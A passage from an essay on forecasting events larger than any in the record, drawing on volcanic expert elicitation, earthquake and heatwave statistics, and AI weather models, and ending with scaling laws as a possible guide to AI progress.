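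That procedure is the Classical Model, and volcanologists adopted it after a damaging false alarm. Aspinall's *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006) describes how the authorities in Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, ordered a major evacuation in 1976 because the volcano there showed signs of unrest. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1902 eruption on Martinique, which killed as many as 29,000 people. The evacuation lasted several months, but the feared eruption never came. Scientists had quarrelled in public during the crisis, and volcanology lost much of its credibility. In the 1990s, Aspinall and a colleague proposed that volcanologists use a formal method to combine their opinions, and chose the one Roger Cooke had developed at Delft University of Technology. In July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat,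 another Caribbean island, began to erupt after about 400 quiet years, and the scientists there became the first to use the method in a volcanic emergency.

### From known answers to weights

The analyst prepares two sets of questions. Seed questions have answers that the analyst knows and the experts don't, such as the percentage of volcanic deaths that a certain hazard has caused. Target questions are the ones that matter, such as how long lava will take to reach a town, and nobody knows the answers. For every question, the experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which are the numbers they believe the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval.

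The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures how far an expert's results are from this pattern with the formula

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in bin i and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there. D is 0 if the two match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by bad luck. To find it, the analyst multiplies D by twice the number of seed questions and looks up the result in a standard statistical table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

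Suppose that an expert's results are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half of the true values fall outside the 90% intervals. Then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.51

and 2 × 20 × 0.51 is about 20.4, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.0001. The same calculation for other results gives these scores:

| True values in the four bins | True values outside the 90% intervals | Calibration score |
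|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.24 |

The last row shows a timid expert whose intervals are so wide that they always contain the true value. This expert loses some of the score, but far less than an overconfident expert does.

The calibration score measures how strong the evidence of poor calibration is, not how poor the calibration is. An expert whose intervals miss 20% of the time, equally often on each side, scores 0.62 on 20 questions but only 0.03 on 100, because chance is a less plausible explanation for that miss rate in a larger sample. A good score on a short list of seed questions is therefore weak evidence that an expert is well calibrated.

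The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher when the intervals are narrower. For each question, the analyst takes a range wide enough to hold every expert's answers, with a margin of usually 10% at each end. The score is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of that range that bin i covers. Suppose that the question is how many hours lava will take to reach a village and the range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who answers 10, 30 and 60 scores 0.41. The true value plays no part in this score, so an expert can be very informative and wrong.

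An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Aspinall notes that with 20 seed questions and ten experts, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. If the expert with the narrow interval above had missed ten of the 20 seed questions and the expert with the wide interval had missed four, the expert with the wide interval would get almost 1,600 times as much weight as the other.

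To combine the answers to a target question, the analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a probability distribution and takes the weighted average of the distributions, a method called linear pooling. If the expert with the large weight gives an event a 10% chance and the overconfident expert gives it 60%, the pooled answer is 10%, compared with 35% under equal weights. The overconfident expert has almost no influence, even if that expert alone has noticed a new danger.

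Finally, experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. The theory behind the method requires a cut-off but does not fix its value. The analyst can let software find the value that gives the pooled answers the best score on the seed questions, or can choose a more lenient one. In a British study of dam safety, the people who commissioned the work insisted that at least six of the 11 experts keep some weight. On Montserrat, the ratio between the highest and lowest weights was 48,000 to 1 under the standard settings, and Aspinall shows that it falls to 27 to 1 if the analyst makes the calibration test less strict. Two competent analysts can therefore get different forecasts from the same answers.

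The method assumes that an expert's performance on the seed questions is a guide to performance on the target questions, and Aspinall calls this assumption fundamental. Analysts can check whether the weights predict accuracy on further questions of the same kind, but nobody can check this in advance for an eruption unlike any in the historical record. The assumption was weak even on Montserrat, where scientists drew up the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks of the crisis and asked about general matters such as the cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall concedes that such a test of expertise is harder to justify in volcanology than in a more precisely defined field such as meteorology.

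### Seventeen years at one volcano

The eruption on Montserrat went on for years and destroyed the capital, Plymouth. In June 1997, a flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the area the authorities had closed. The first comprehensive risk assessment followed that December. From then on, a panel of scientists usually met every six months to estimate the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, such as an explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, generally for the year ahead. The panel had computer models, knowledge of similar volcanoes and data from Montserrat's own volcano, one of the most closely monitored in the world.

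Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the panel's scenario probabilities with what happened. They classed 75 of the scenarios as critical to people's lives, and 83% of the forecasts for those scenarios had a positive Brier skill score, meaning they were closer to the outcome than a baseline forecast. Aspinall and Wadge had both worked on the assessments.

How much the panel achieved depends on how good the baseline was, and Aspinall and Wadge describe it only as "uninformed". Suppose that the panel gave a scenario a 10% chance and it did not happen. The skill score is 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 0.96 against a baseline of 50%, but 1 − 0.01/0.0025 = −3 against a baseline of 5%, which might come from counting past events at the volcano. If the baseline was 50%, a positive score shows only that the panel's probability was on the correct side of 50%, which it was not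 for about 13 of the 75 scenarios. The percentage of positive scores also doesn't measure how large the errors were.

Even so, this is better evidence than most expert panels can offer. The forecasts concerned matters of life and death, the scientists made them in advance, and there were enough outcomes to count. But the panel was forecasting a familiar process. The volcano had been erupting for more than two years before the first of these assessments, and the panel reassessed it repeatedly, with new results to learn from each time. According to Aspinall and Wadge, no hazard surprised the scientists, and none was larger or more intense than the scenarios they had considered. That is to the panel's credit, but it also means the 110 forecasts don't show how well the panel would do if a volcano went beyond what the scientists had imagined.

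The Montserrat panel gave probabilities for a year ahead, but the scientists regarded each assessment as valid only until the next significant event, because that event would change the conditions behind their judgements. AI panels don't usually follow this rule. If they did, LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of the time horizon would have expired as soon as METR published its result for Mythos. The rule keeps forecasters from relying on outdated judgements, but it helps only after the first surprise.

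### An imagined eruption on La Réunion

A different group of volcanologists used the Classical Model for an eruption outside their experience. Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion in the Indian Ocean, erupts about twice a year, nearly always inside its caldera, a large uninhabited crater. Tadini, Harris and colleagues (2022) report in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* that the volcano's observatory, founded in 1979, had recorded 81 eruptions inside the caldera and two outside it by April 2021. That month they asked 28 experts from nine countries to imagine an eruption outside the caldera, just uphill from La Plaine des Palmistes, a town of about 6,000 people.

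The experts met by video. They included university and observatory scientists, doctoral students, three civil protection officers and a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for more than 30 years. The analysts sent out four bulletins that described a developing crisis in the format the observatory uses for real ones. After each bulletin the experts had 20 minutes to answer three questions without looking anything up. The first bulletin described earthquakes and ground movement beneath the town, after a week of intense seismic activity at depth. The table gives the pooled medians, with the 90% intervals in brackets, for five of the 12 questions:

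| Question | Weighted by performance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption within six hours | 41% (6% to 90%) | 42% (5% to 87%) |
| Length of the main fissure | 0.9 km (0.2 to 17 km) | 0.8 km (0.05 to 10 km) |
| How much longer the eruption will last, asked just after it begins | 29 days (5 to 160 days) | 30 days (4 days to 3.9 years) |
| Time for lava to cut through the town | 6 hours (0.7 to 32 hours) | 6 hours (0.7 to 32 hours) |
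| Chance that lava reaches the ocean | 68% (30% to 97%) | 68% (17% to 97%) |

These intervals are so wide that an official deciding whether to evacuate the town would learn that the chance of an eruption by evening was anywhere from slight to very high. For a single decision, the official could reasonably act on the distribution's average, which is about 45% if we spread the probability evenly within each bin. The width is still useful because it shows that the panel is unsure of that figure and that new information could easily change it.

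Weighting the experts by performance made almost no difference to the chance of an eruption within six hours, but it did change some of the extremes. With equal weights, the panel gave a 5% chance that the eruption would last more than 3.9 years. Performance weighting reduced that limit to 160 days, but raised the upper limit for the length of the fissure from 10 to 17 kilometres. Tadini and colleagues trace the 3.9 years and the 17 kilometres to other volcanoes. Several of the experts knew of very long eruptions, such as the one at Kīlauea in Hawaii. The figure of 17 kilometres is closer to the length of dykes, the sheets of magma that push through rock underground, at volcanoes such as Kīlauea and Krafla in Iceland. Experts from Hawaii and Iceland had given talks on these volcanoes in the preceding days. Knowledge of other volcanoes thus led the experts to consider possibilities that Piton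 de la Fournaise's recent history did not suggest. Performance weighting kept the very long fissure and discarded the very long eruption, and nobody knows whether that was right.

The pooled median of 41% also hides a disagreement. Under performance weighting, the scientists' probabilities for an eruption within six hours clustered around 90% and the civil protection group's around 20%, so the median was close to neither view. The scientists also gave higher probabilities for dangerous developments on other questions. But the split may not reflect a general difference between the professions, because the civil protection group had only four members, including the journalist, and only two of them had any weight.

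The forecasts depended heavily on a few people. The cut-off that performed best on the seed questions, a calibration score of 0.43, would have given weight to only two of the 28 experts. The analysts chose 0.01 instead, which gave weight to eight. Tadini and colleagues defend this as good practice for a difficult problem with little data, which seems right, since a forecast from two people would be fragile. But even with the lower cut-off, the two best performers had 48% of the weight between them. Without them, the pooled distributions would have peaked in different places, and in a real crisis those two experts might have been unavailable.

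### The seed question that the analysts dropped

The analysts began with 16 seed questions. Fourteen concerned the island's terrain and population and the past eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise. The other two were about lava eruptions and remote sensing more generally, and the training the experts received beforehand was not enough to answer them. On one of them, the experts' answers were widely scattered, with much larger uncertainties than on any other seed question. Tadini and colleagues suggest this question may have been an extreme case, too loosely related to the volcano they were studying. Removing it significantly improved the group's overall performance.

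Analysts often drop a seed question, with good reason if its wording is ambiguous or its answers don't help distinguish the better experts from the worse. But the panel was asked to forecast an eruption that was extreme for this volcano. The discarded question may have been more like that eruption than the 15 remaining questions, most of which were about familiar facts.

With so few questions, a single one can change an expert's calibration score a good deal. If the true values for 15 questions fall 2, 5, 6 and 2 in an expert's four bins, the score is 0.33. If a sixteenth true value falls above the expert's interval, the score drops to 0.12. Removing a question after seeing the answers also changes what the score means. The score is meant to be the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly, which is true only if the analyst does not choose the questions according to how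 the experts did on them.

The remaining scores suggest that the experts with the most weight gave reasonable intervals for facts about Piton de la Fournaise and its surroundings. They don't show that those experts were calibrated on eruptions outside the historical record. Experts did badly on the question that came closest to testing this, but one question is too few to show that they were poorly calibrated. An analyst who applied the Classical Model to AI would have the same problem, because seed questions about ordinary benchmark results are easy to write, while a question about a breakthrough that surprised everyone would look like an outlier.

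The second bulletin in the exercise included the observatory's standard map of seismic tremor, which covers the caldera. The source of the tremor lay beyond the map's north-western corner, and one of the experts asked whether this was a mistake. The location was correct, because the scenario put the eruption outside the caldera. Every eruption since the observatory introduced the map had been inside the caldera or very close to it. Tadini and colleagues acknowledge that memories of 81 typical eruptions may have influenced the local experts' thinking, a point raised by a local participant. They also expect an eruption outside the caldera to behave differently, because its magma would rise directly from a deep reservoir and bypass the system that feeds the usual ones. If so, the 81 eruptions would be poor evidence for forecasting such an eruption.

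The eruption was imaginary, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecasts. The exercise shows that the experts were very uncertain and disagreed with each other, but not that they were wrong. Wide intervals may be what a well-calibrated panel should give in such a case. The panel did better than many AI forecasters in one respect, because its pooled forecasts made clear how little it knew.

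### Inconsistent probabilities

Some of the spread may have come from the difficulty of expressing a belief as a number. Questions that asked for percentages produced the most uncertain answers in the exercise, and Tadini and colleagues suspect that the experts had trouble translating words such as "likely" into figures. They suggest asking experts to imagine 100 or 1,000 very similar volcanoes in the same condition and estimate how many would erupt. This helps clarify the question, but it doesn't tell the experts how those volcanoes would behave, which nobody has observed.

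Volcanologists also have this trouble with their own volcanoes. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, analyse a 2011 survey of 95 scientists at volcano observatories about the volcano they worked on. They rated how likely a major eruption was within three, 30 and 300 years, first in words and then as "1 chance in" some number. They also said within how many years an eruption was certain, and within how many there was at least a 50:50 chance of one.

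Twenty-one of the 95 scientists would not give numerical probabilities, some because they thought the uncertainty was too great. Of the 70 whose answers Donovan and colleagues could check for consistency, 50 contradicted themselves. Eighteen gave a longer period for an eruption to have a 50:50 chance than for it to be certain. Thirty-one gave a low probability of an eruption in the next 300 years but also named a much shorter period in which one was certain. Some gave a higher probability for the next three years than for the next 30, which is impossible because the 30 years include the three.

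Almost four-fifths of the scientists appear to have got from one period to the next by multiplying by a whole number, often ten. This works for small probabilities over short periods but not for larger ones. If an eruption has a constant 1% chance in any three years, its chance in 30 years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%, so multiplying by ten is nearly right. Its chance in 300 years is 63%, while multiplying by ten again would give almost 100%. Starting from 20% in three years, multiplying by ten gives an impossible 200%.

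The survey probably exaggerates the problem. The scientists answered informally, without a facilitator who could have corrected many of the contradictions in minutes. Donovan and colleagues suggest that some may have taken "within 30 years" to exclude an eruption they expected within three. But the scientists' confidence was mostly unrelated to whether their answers were consistent, so officials could not have used it to identify the sounder forecasts. Even consistent probabilities can all be far too low, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

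### When a volcano changes its behaviour

Forecasts of real eruptions can be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of La Réunion's imagined one. Some come from statistical models, which avoid inconsistency because they calculate every probability from the same formula. Bebbington's *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of volcanic eruption onsets* tests forecasts from such models, made between 1995 and 2011, of when various volcanoes would next erupt. Each forecast assigned probabilities to every possible waiting time, and Bebbington looked at where the actual waiting time fell in that distribution. If the forecasts are right, about a tenth of the waiting times should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next and so on.

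The waiting times at Mount Etna in Sicily did not fit this pattern, and Bebbington attributes the failure to a change in the volcano's behaviour. One of the models assumed a constant average rate of eruptions, so it could not adapt if Etna became more active. Bebbington also raises the possibility that observers had become better at recording summit eruptions, which would account for part of the apparent change. When he left Etna out, the other forecasts fitted better. Separating Etna from the rest was useful because it showed where the method failed. It would have been misleading only if he had presented the better result as evidence that the method worked in general.

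In 2018, the staff of the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory expected Kīlauea to go on as before. *The cascading origin of the 2018 Kīlauea eruption*, by Patrick, Houghton and colleagues, reconstructs what the staff thought at each stage. The volcano had been erupting almost continuously since 1983 at or near a vent called Puʻu ʻŌʻō. In March and April 2018, the ground swelled and the lava lakes rose, which showed that pressure was building. The same signs had come before new vents opened at or near Puʻu ʻŌʻō in 2011, 2014 and 2016, and the staff agreed that this would most likely happen again. On 17 April, they warned the public that a new vent could form there at any time.

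On 30 April, magma broke through beside Puʻu ʻŌʻō as expected, then travelled about 20 kilometres down the volcano's flank within days. On 3 May, lava came up in a housing estate. The eruption destroyed more than 700 structures and produced about one cubic kilometre of lava, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 cubic kilometres in earlier eruptions on that part of the flank. The floor of the summit crater, 40 kilometres away, collapsed. The scientists had accurately forecast the start of the eruption, but not its location or size.

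Only part of this was outside the historical record. Lava had erupted from the lower flank four times in the previous 200 years, most recently around 1960, and an eruption there in 1840 had also caused the crater floor to collapse. The volume was new for that area, and so was the combination of events, because no earlier eruption there had begun during a long eruption higher up. Patrick and colleagues, several of whom worked at the observatory, call the episode a cautionary tale about relying too much on recent activity. They think the familiar signs of pressure may have distracted the staff from the volcano's longer history. Their account has the benefit of hindsight, and it was reasonable to expect a fourth case like the previous three, but the staff gave too little attention to less likely outcomes that would do far more damage.

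The staff corrected the forecast quickly because earthquakes let them follow the magma. Early on 1 May, less than 15 hours after the first breakthrough, they warned that lava might emerge somewhere new. When the lava lake at the summit began to drain, they remembered that a lava lake had also drained there before explosions in 1924. On 9 May, they announced a greater risk of explosions in the coming weeks, and the explosions began within about a week.

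## Events larger than any in the record

The staff at Kīlauea could correct their forecast as the magma moved, but engineers have to choose the height of a dam or sea wall decades before the flood that tests it. They need to know the probability of a flood larger than any in the historical record, and hazard scientists have a standard method for estimating it.

### How a short record can imply a ceiling

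Scientists take the largest value from each year, such as the temperature on the hottest day, and fit a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to these annual maxima. The theory behind this resembles the one that makes the bell curve so common. Averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve, and maxima of many independent values tend towards a GEV distribution, if they settle into any stable pattern at all. In the form used by Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, the chance that a year's maximum is no higher than y is

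exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location, μ, is roughly a typical annual maximum. The scale, σ, is larger if the maxima vary more from year to year. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the probability falls for very large values. Scientists use the fitted distribution to calculate return levels. The 100-year return level, for example, is the value that each year's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding.

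If the shape is zero or positive, the distribution has no upper limit. If the shape is negative, it has a ceiling at

μ − σ/ξ

Suppose a town's temperature record gives a location of 36°C, a scale of 2 and a shape of −0.25. The ceiling is then 36 + 2/0.25 = 44°C, so a day of 45°C has a probability of exactly zero. The table shows the effect of changing only the shape.

| Shape | 10-year return level | 100-year return level | 1,000-year return level | Ceiling | Chance of 45°C or more in a year |
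|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39.4°C | 41.5°C | 42.6°C | 44°C | 0 |
| −0.1 | 40.0°C | 43.4°C | 46.0°C | 56°C | 1 in 400 |
| 0 | 40.5°C | 45.2°C | 49.8°C | none | 1 in 90 |

The 10-year levels are within about a degree of each other, so a few decades of data can hardly distinguish the three shapes. But a day of 45°C is impossible under one shape and likely within a long lifetime under another. An analyst who reports only the best-fitting ceiling hides this uncertainty, and someone who takes that ceiling literally will not prepare for 45°C.

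### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Experts can also set an upper limit on the size of an event without fitting a curve. Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, estimates how large an earthquake each part of the country should expect. At the beginning of 2011, its experts gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, on the north-eastern coast, within 30 years. They allowed for about magnitude 8 if that section of the fault broke together with the neighbouring one. On 11 March, several sections broke at once and produced an earthquake of about magnitude 9. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, mostly because of the tsunami.

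Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which the energy released grows by a factor of 10 to the power of 1.5 for each whole step. The earthquake therefore released

10^(1.5 × (9 − 8)) ≈ 32

times as much energy as the largest one that the experts had allowed for off Miyagi, and about 180 times as much as the one they considered almost certain. On a calibration curve, the 99% forecast could count as a success, because a large earthquake did strike the area within 30 years.

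There was evidence of a larger event. A court chronicle describes an earthquake and tsunami in the year 869 that drowned about 1,000 people. From about 1990, geologists found sand that this tsunami had carried kilometres inland across the Sendai plain, and older layers of tsunami sand beneath it. In 2001, Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years, so another might be due.

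The official assessment did not yet include the 869 earthquake. It relied mainly on earthquakes from the previous four centuries, which seismologists could assign to particular sections of the fault. The evidence for the 869 earthquake was one chronicle and scattered sand, too little to determine its location or size with confidence. The experts were finishing a revised assessment that included it when the fault broke.

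The revised magnitude would probably still have been too low. In models, an earthquake of only about magnitude 8.4, with an eighth of the energy of a magnitude 9, was enough to reproduce the known sand deposits. In 2011, the water ran well beyond the sand it deposited, and researchers who allowed for this later raised the estimate for the 869 earthquake to at least 8.6. But a planner who used the deposits as evidence would have known that a tsunami could cross the Sendai plain, which mattered more for evacuation than the exact magnitude.

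Seismologists disagree about what failed. Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu criticised how experts make earthquake hazard maps, including the assumption that faults break in familiar sections, and called for objective tests of the maps. Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda defended the method, arguing that it combines whatever magnitudes and rates experts supply, and that in this case the experts had supplied too small a maximum. They are right about the arithmetic. If the experts had included a magnitude 9 earthquake with a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the method would have given it a 3% chance within 30 years. However, the method doesn't help experts choose the maximum, which is the hardest part of the problem.

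A theory of how faults work could have helped, but the best-known one led seismologists to underestimate the largest possible earthquake, just as a short record can. Since 1980, many had believed that the very largest earthquakes happened only where young sea floor slid quickly beneath another plate, and the sea floor off north-eastern Japan is old. The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 undermined the theory because it was larger than the theory allowed. Some seismologists then argued that nobody could rule out magnitude 9 on any long fault of this type.

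Longer records can help, and at Sendai a record of a thousand years was far better than one of four hundred, but they help less when the process changes. Wilson (2017), in *Volcanoes*, notes that a record long enough for sound statistics may include eruptions fed by a body of magma that no longer exists. Even a very long record can lack anything like the next event, and Wilson questions how a unique event can be forecast. The volcanic field beneath Auckland, in New Zealand, is more than 190,000 years old and has 53 centres of eruption, but the youngest, Rangitoto, produced 40% to 50% of all the field's magma some 500 years ago.

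### The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records in the north-western United States and western Canada by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. It reached 39.7°C in 2021, and the previous record was 34.0°C.

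A generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution fitted to the years up to 2020, with a location parameter that rose as the world warmed, described those years very well. Its shape parameter was negative, which implied an upper limit of about 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The heatwave was about four degrees hotter than that limit. The good fit to ordinary summers was not evidence that the limit was real.

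Philip and colleagues tried two other ways of fitting the data. In one, they still left out the 2021 temperature but rejected any distribution that made it impossible. The resulting fit gave a return period of at least 10,000 years and matched the earlier summers noticeably less well. In the other, they included 2021 as an ordinary data point, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. They used the 1,000-year figure but acknowledged that none of the three approaches was fully satisfactory.

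Including the 2021 heatwave when fitting the distribution assumes that it came from the same process as earlier heatwaves. Philip and colleagues made that assumption but recognised that feedbacks in a warmer climate might instead have amplified the heat. Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers found the GEV distribution fit badly at many weather stations once 2021 was added, which suggests that the process was different. It is also unsurprising that an event is possible under a distribution fitted to data that include it. The refitted distribution may be useful for planning, but nobody could have used it to make a forecast in 2020 because it depends on data from 2021.

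Zhang and colleagues used records from 438 weather stations in the United States for 1950 to 2020 to test whether a better model of those years would have allowed for the temperatures of 2021. When they analysed each station separately and accounted only for greenhouse gases, 38% of the stations had a 2021 temperature above their estimated ceiling. Adding drought, El Niño and the growth of cities reduced this to 28%. Also using data from nearby stations in each station's estimate reduced it to 10.3%, and accounting for the fact that one heatwave affects many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%.

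A town that has never had an extreme heatwave can learn from a similar town that has. That is a gain, but Zhang and colleagues built their model after seeing what it needed to explain. Without the variable for urban growth, the last figure would have been 9.4%. A ceiling above 39.7°C also doesn't mean that reaching 39.7°C is likely enough for anyone to act on. Another group, whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, found comparable extremes in a large set of climate simulations, but only about once in 100,000 years.

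Forecast centres, however, predicted the extraordinary temperatures several days in advance. Their task was easier in one respect, because they could observe the weather that was about to produce the heat. But they also had a model that still worked at temperatures the region had never recorded, because the equations for how air warms as it sinks and compresses don't depend on the local record. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), the heat came from a strong ridge of high pressure, sinking air, winds blowing towards the sea and near-maximum sunshine. Earlier heatwaves had similar conditions, but in 2021 several of these conditions were exceptionally strong. Forecasters could use the equations to calculate their combined effect at these new strengths, whereas the GEV distribution was based only on the temperatures that earlier combinations had produced.

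### Weather models that learn from past weather

Since 2022, machine learning has let researchers compare these two ways of forecasting directly. Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere. Learned models such as GraphCast and FourCastNet find patterns in decades of past weather, and they now beat conventional models on most overall scores. Researchers can remove extreme events from a learned model's training data and test whether it can still forecast them, which they cannot do with a human expert's memory.

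Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied how the AI weather model FourCastNet forecasts cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They removed all data from times when there was a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or stronger, about a quarter of the total, and trained the model on the rest. They then tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class. A cyclone's central air pressure falls as it strengthens, and in these data Category 5 corresponds to less than 970 hectopascals. The model's forecasts barely went below 980. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

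A version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as one trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather and weaker cyclones as well as the others did, so its good record on familiar cases gave no warning of the failure.

The model did much better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. It then predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would strengthen, and many of its forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, it performed about as well as the version trained on everything. It could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another. The training data had always included storms outside the tropics, which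 often have equally low pressure, but these did not help because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture.

The same distinction may explain why two learned weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, successfully predicted extreme rain around Dubai in April 2024. The rain reached 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the highest local value in the models' training data, and both models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this success to the many similar storms elsewhere in the training data that had as much rain or more. It reports no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. The researchers did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms,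 which would have been the most direct test.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) made a much broader comparison. It covered every temperature and wind speed over land in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record for the month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. Three learned models were mostly more accurate than the leading European physical model across all weather, but the physical model was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author, said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that learned models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

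Wessel, Spuler and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026). The learned models in the comparison had been trained to minimise their average squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, such a model should predict 40°C, while a single run of a physical model will give something near 36°C or 44°C. If we judge the models only on days that reached 44°C, the physical model will seem better at extremes even if both contain the same information.

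Wessel and colleagues used global temperatures from 2022 to compare newer learned models that produce many possible forecasts with the European centre's set of 50 physical simulations. For record heat three days ahead, the learned models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier skill scores of 24% and 21% relative to the physical simulations. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physical simulations, but only 9% to 17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts. Records happened almost as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, but 1.48 times as often as the physical simulations implied.

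This is a strong reply for heat, and measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported it, though by smaller margins. It is less clear that the models were extrapolating. Almost 800,000 cases counted as records in one year because each small area had its own record for every month and time of day. Many of these events must have resembled hotter weather in another place or month, as the Dubai storm resembled storms elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they tested only one year and one variable. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), WeatherNext 2 predicted the location of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones better than the physical simulations did, but it tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

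Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physical models still forecast record-breaking events better than data-driven models do. But only a handful of the studies dealt with such events, and almost all of those tested models that give a single forecast, the kind of comparison that Wessel and colleagues criticise. Some of the largest and most consistent improvements came from combining physical and data-driven models.

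The cyclone experiments are the clearest evidence, because the researchers controlled the model's training data. The experiments and the heatwave suggest that a forecast can be accurate for an event outside the local record if it rests on a causal model that still holds for that event, or on past cases elsewhere that were as extreme and had the same causes. A long series of milder local cases is a much weaker basis.

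### What might play this part for AI

The nearest thing AI has to a physical law is the scaling relation. As developers train language models with more computing power, the models make smaller errors in predicting the next word of a text. The average error, called the loss, follows a curve of the form

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation and a, b and c are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the part of the loss that computation can reduce. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. That is extrapolation far beyond the record, and it worked.

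But scaling relations are regularities that researchers found in data, and no accepted theory explains them as well as physics explains the weather. In that respect they are closer to the GEV distribution than to the equations for sinking air. Their advantage over the GEV distribution is that researchers have checked them over many orders of magnitude. However, they hold only for a given way of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A curve for the initial training does not cover these gains.

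Loss is an even less reliable guide to useful abilities. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model has to get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. A forecaster who could predict the improvement in each step would also have to know how many steps the task has and whether the model can correct its own mistakes. Nobody knew either in advance for the proof of a famous conjecture.

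Forecasters could use progress in a related field as an analogue, much as cyclones in one ocean served as analogues for those in another. Computers can check both programs and formal proofs, so a training method that improves programming may also improve mathematics. The cyclone experiments suggest giving more weight to a shared mechanism like this than to similar scores in the two fields. In AI, however, researchers often learn that two abilities share a mechanism only after both have improved.

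The comparison with natural hazards is also limited because forecasts can change the course of AI development but not whether a fault slips. AI progress depends on investment, which depends partly on what people expect from AI. A forecast of rapid progress can lead companies to build the data centres that make it come true, and a forecast of danger can lead governments or developers to slow down. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Forecasters can count the data centres already under construction to get some warning of how much computation developers will have. To look further ahead, they also have to predict how investors and governments will react, including to the forecasts themselves.

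## Choosing what to compare an unprecedented event with

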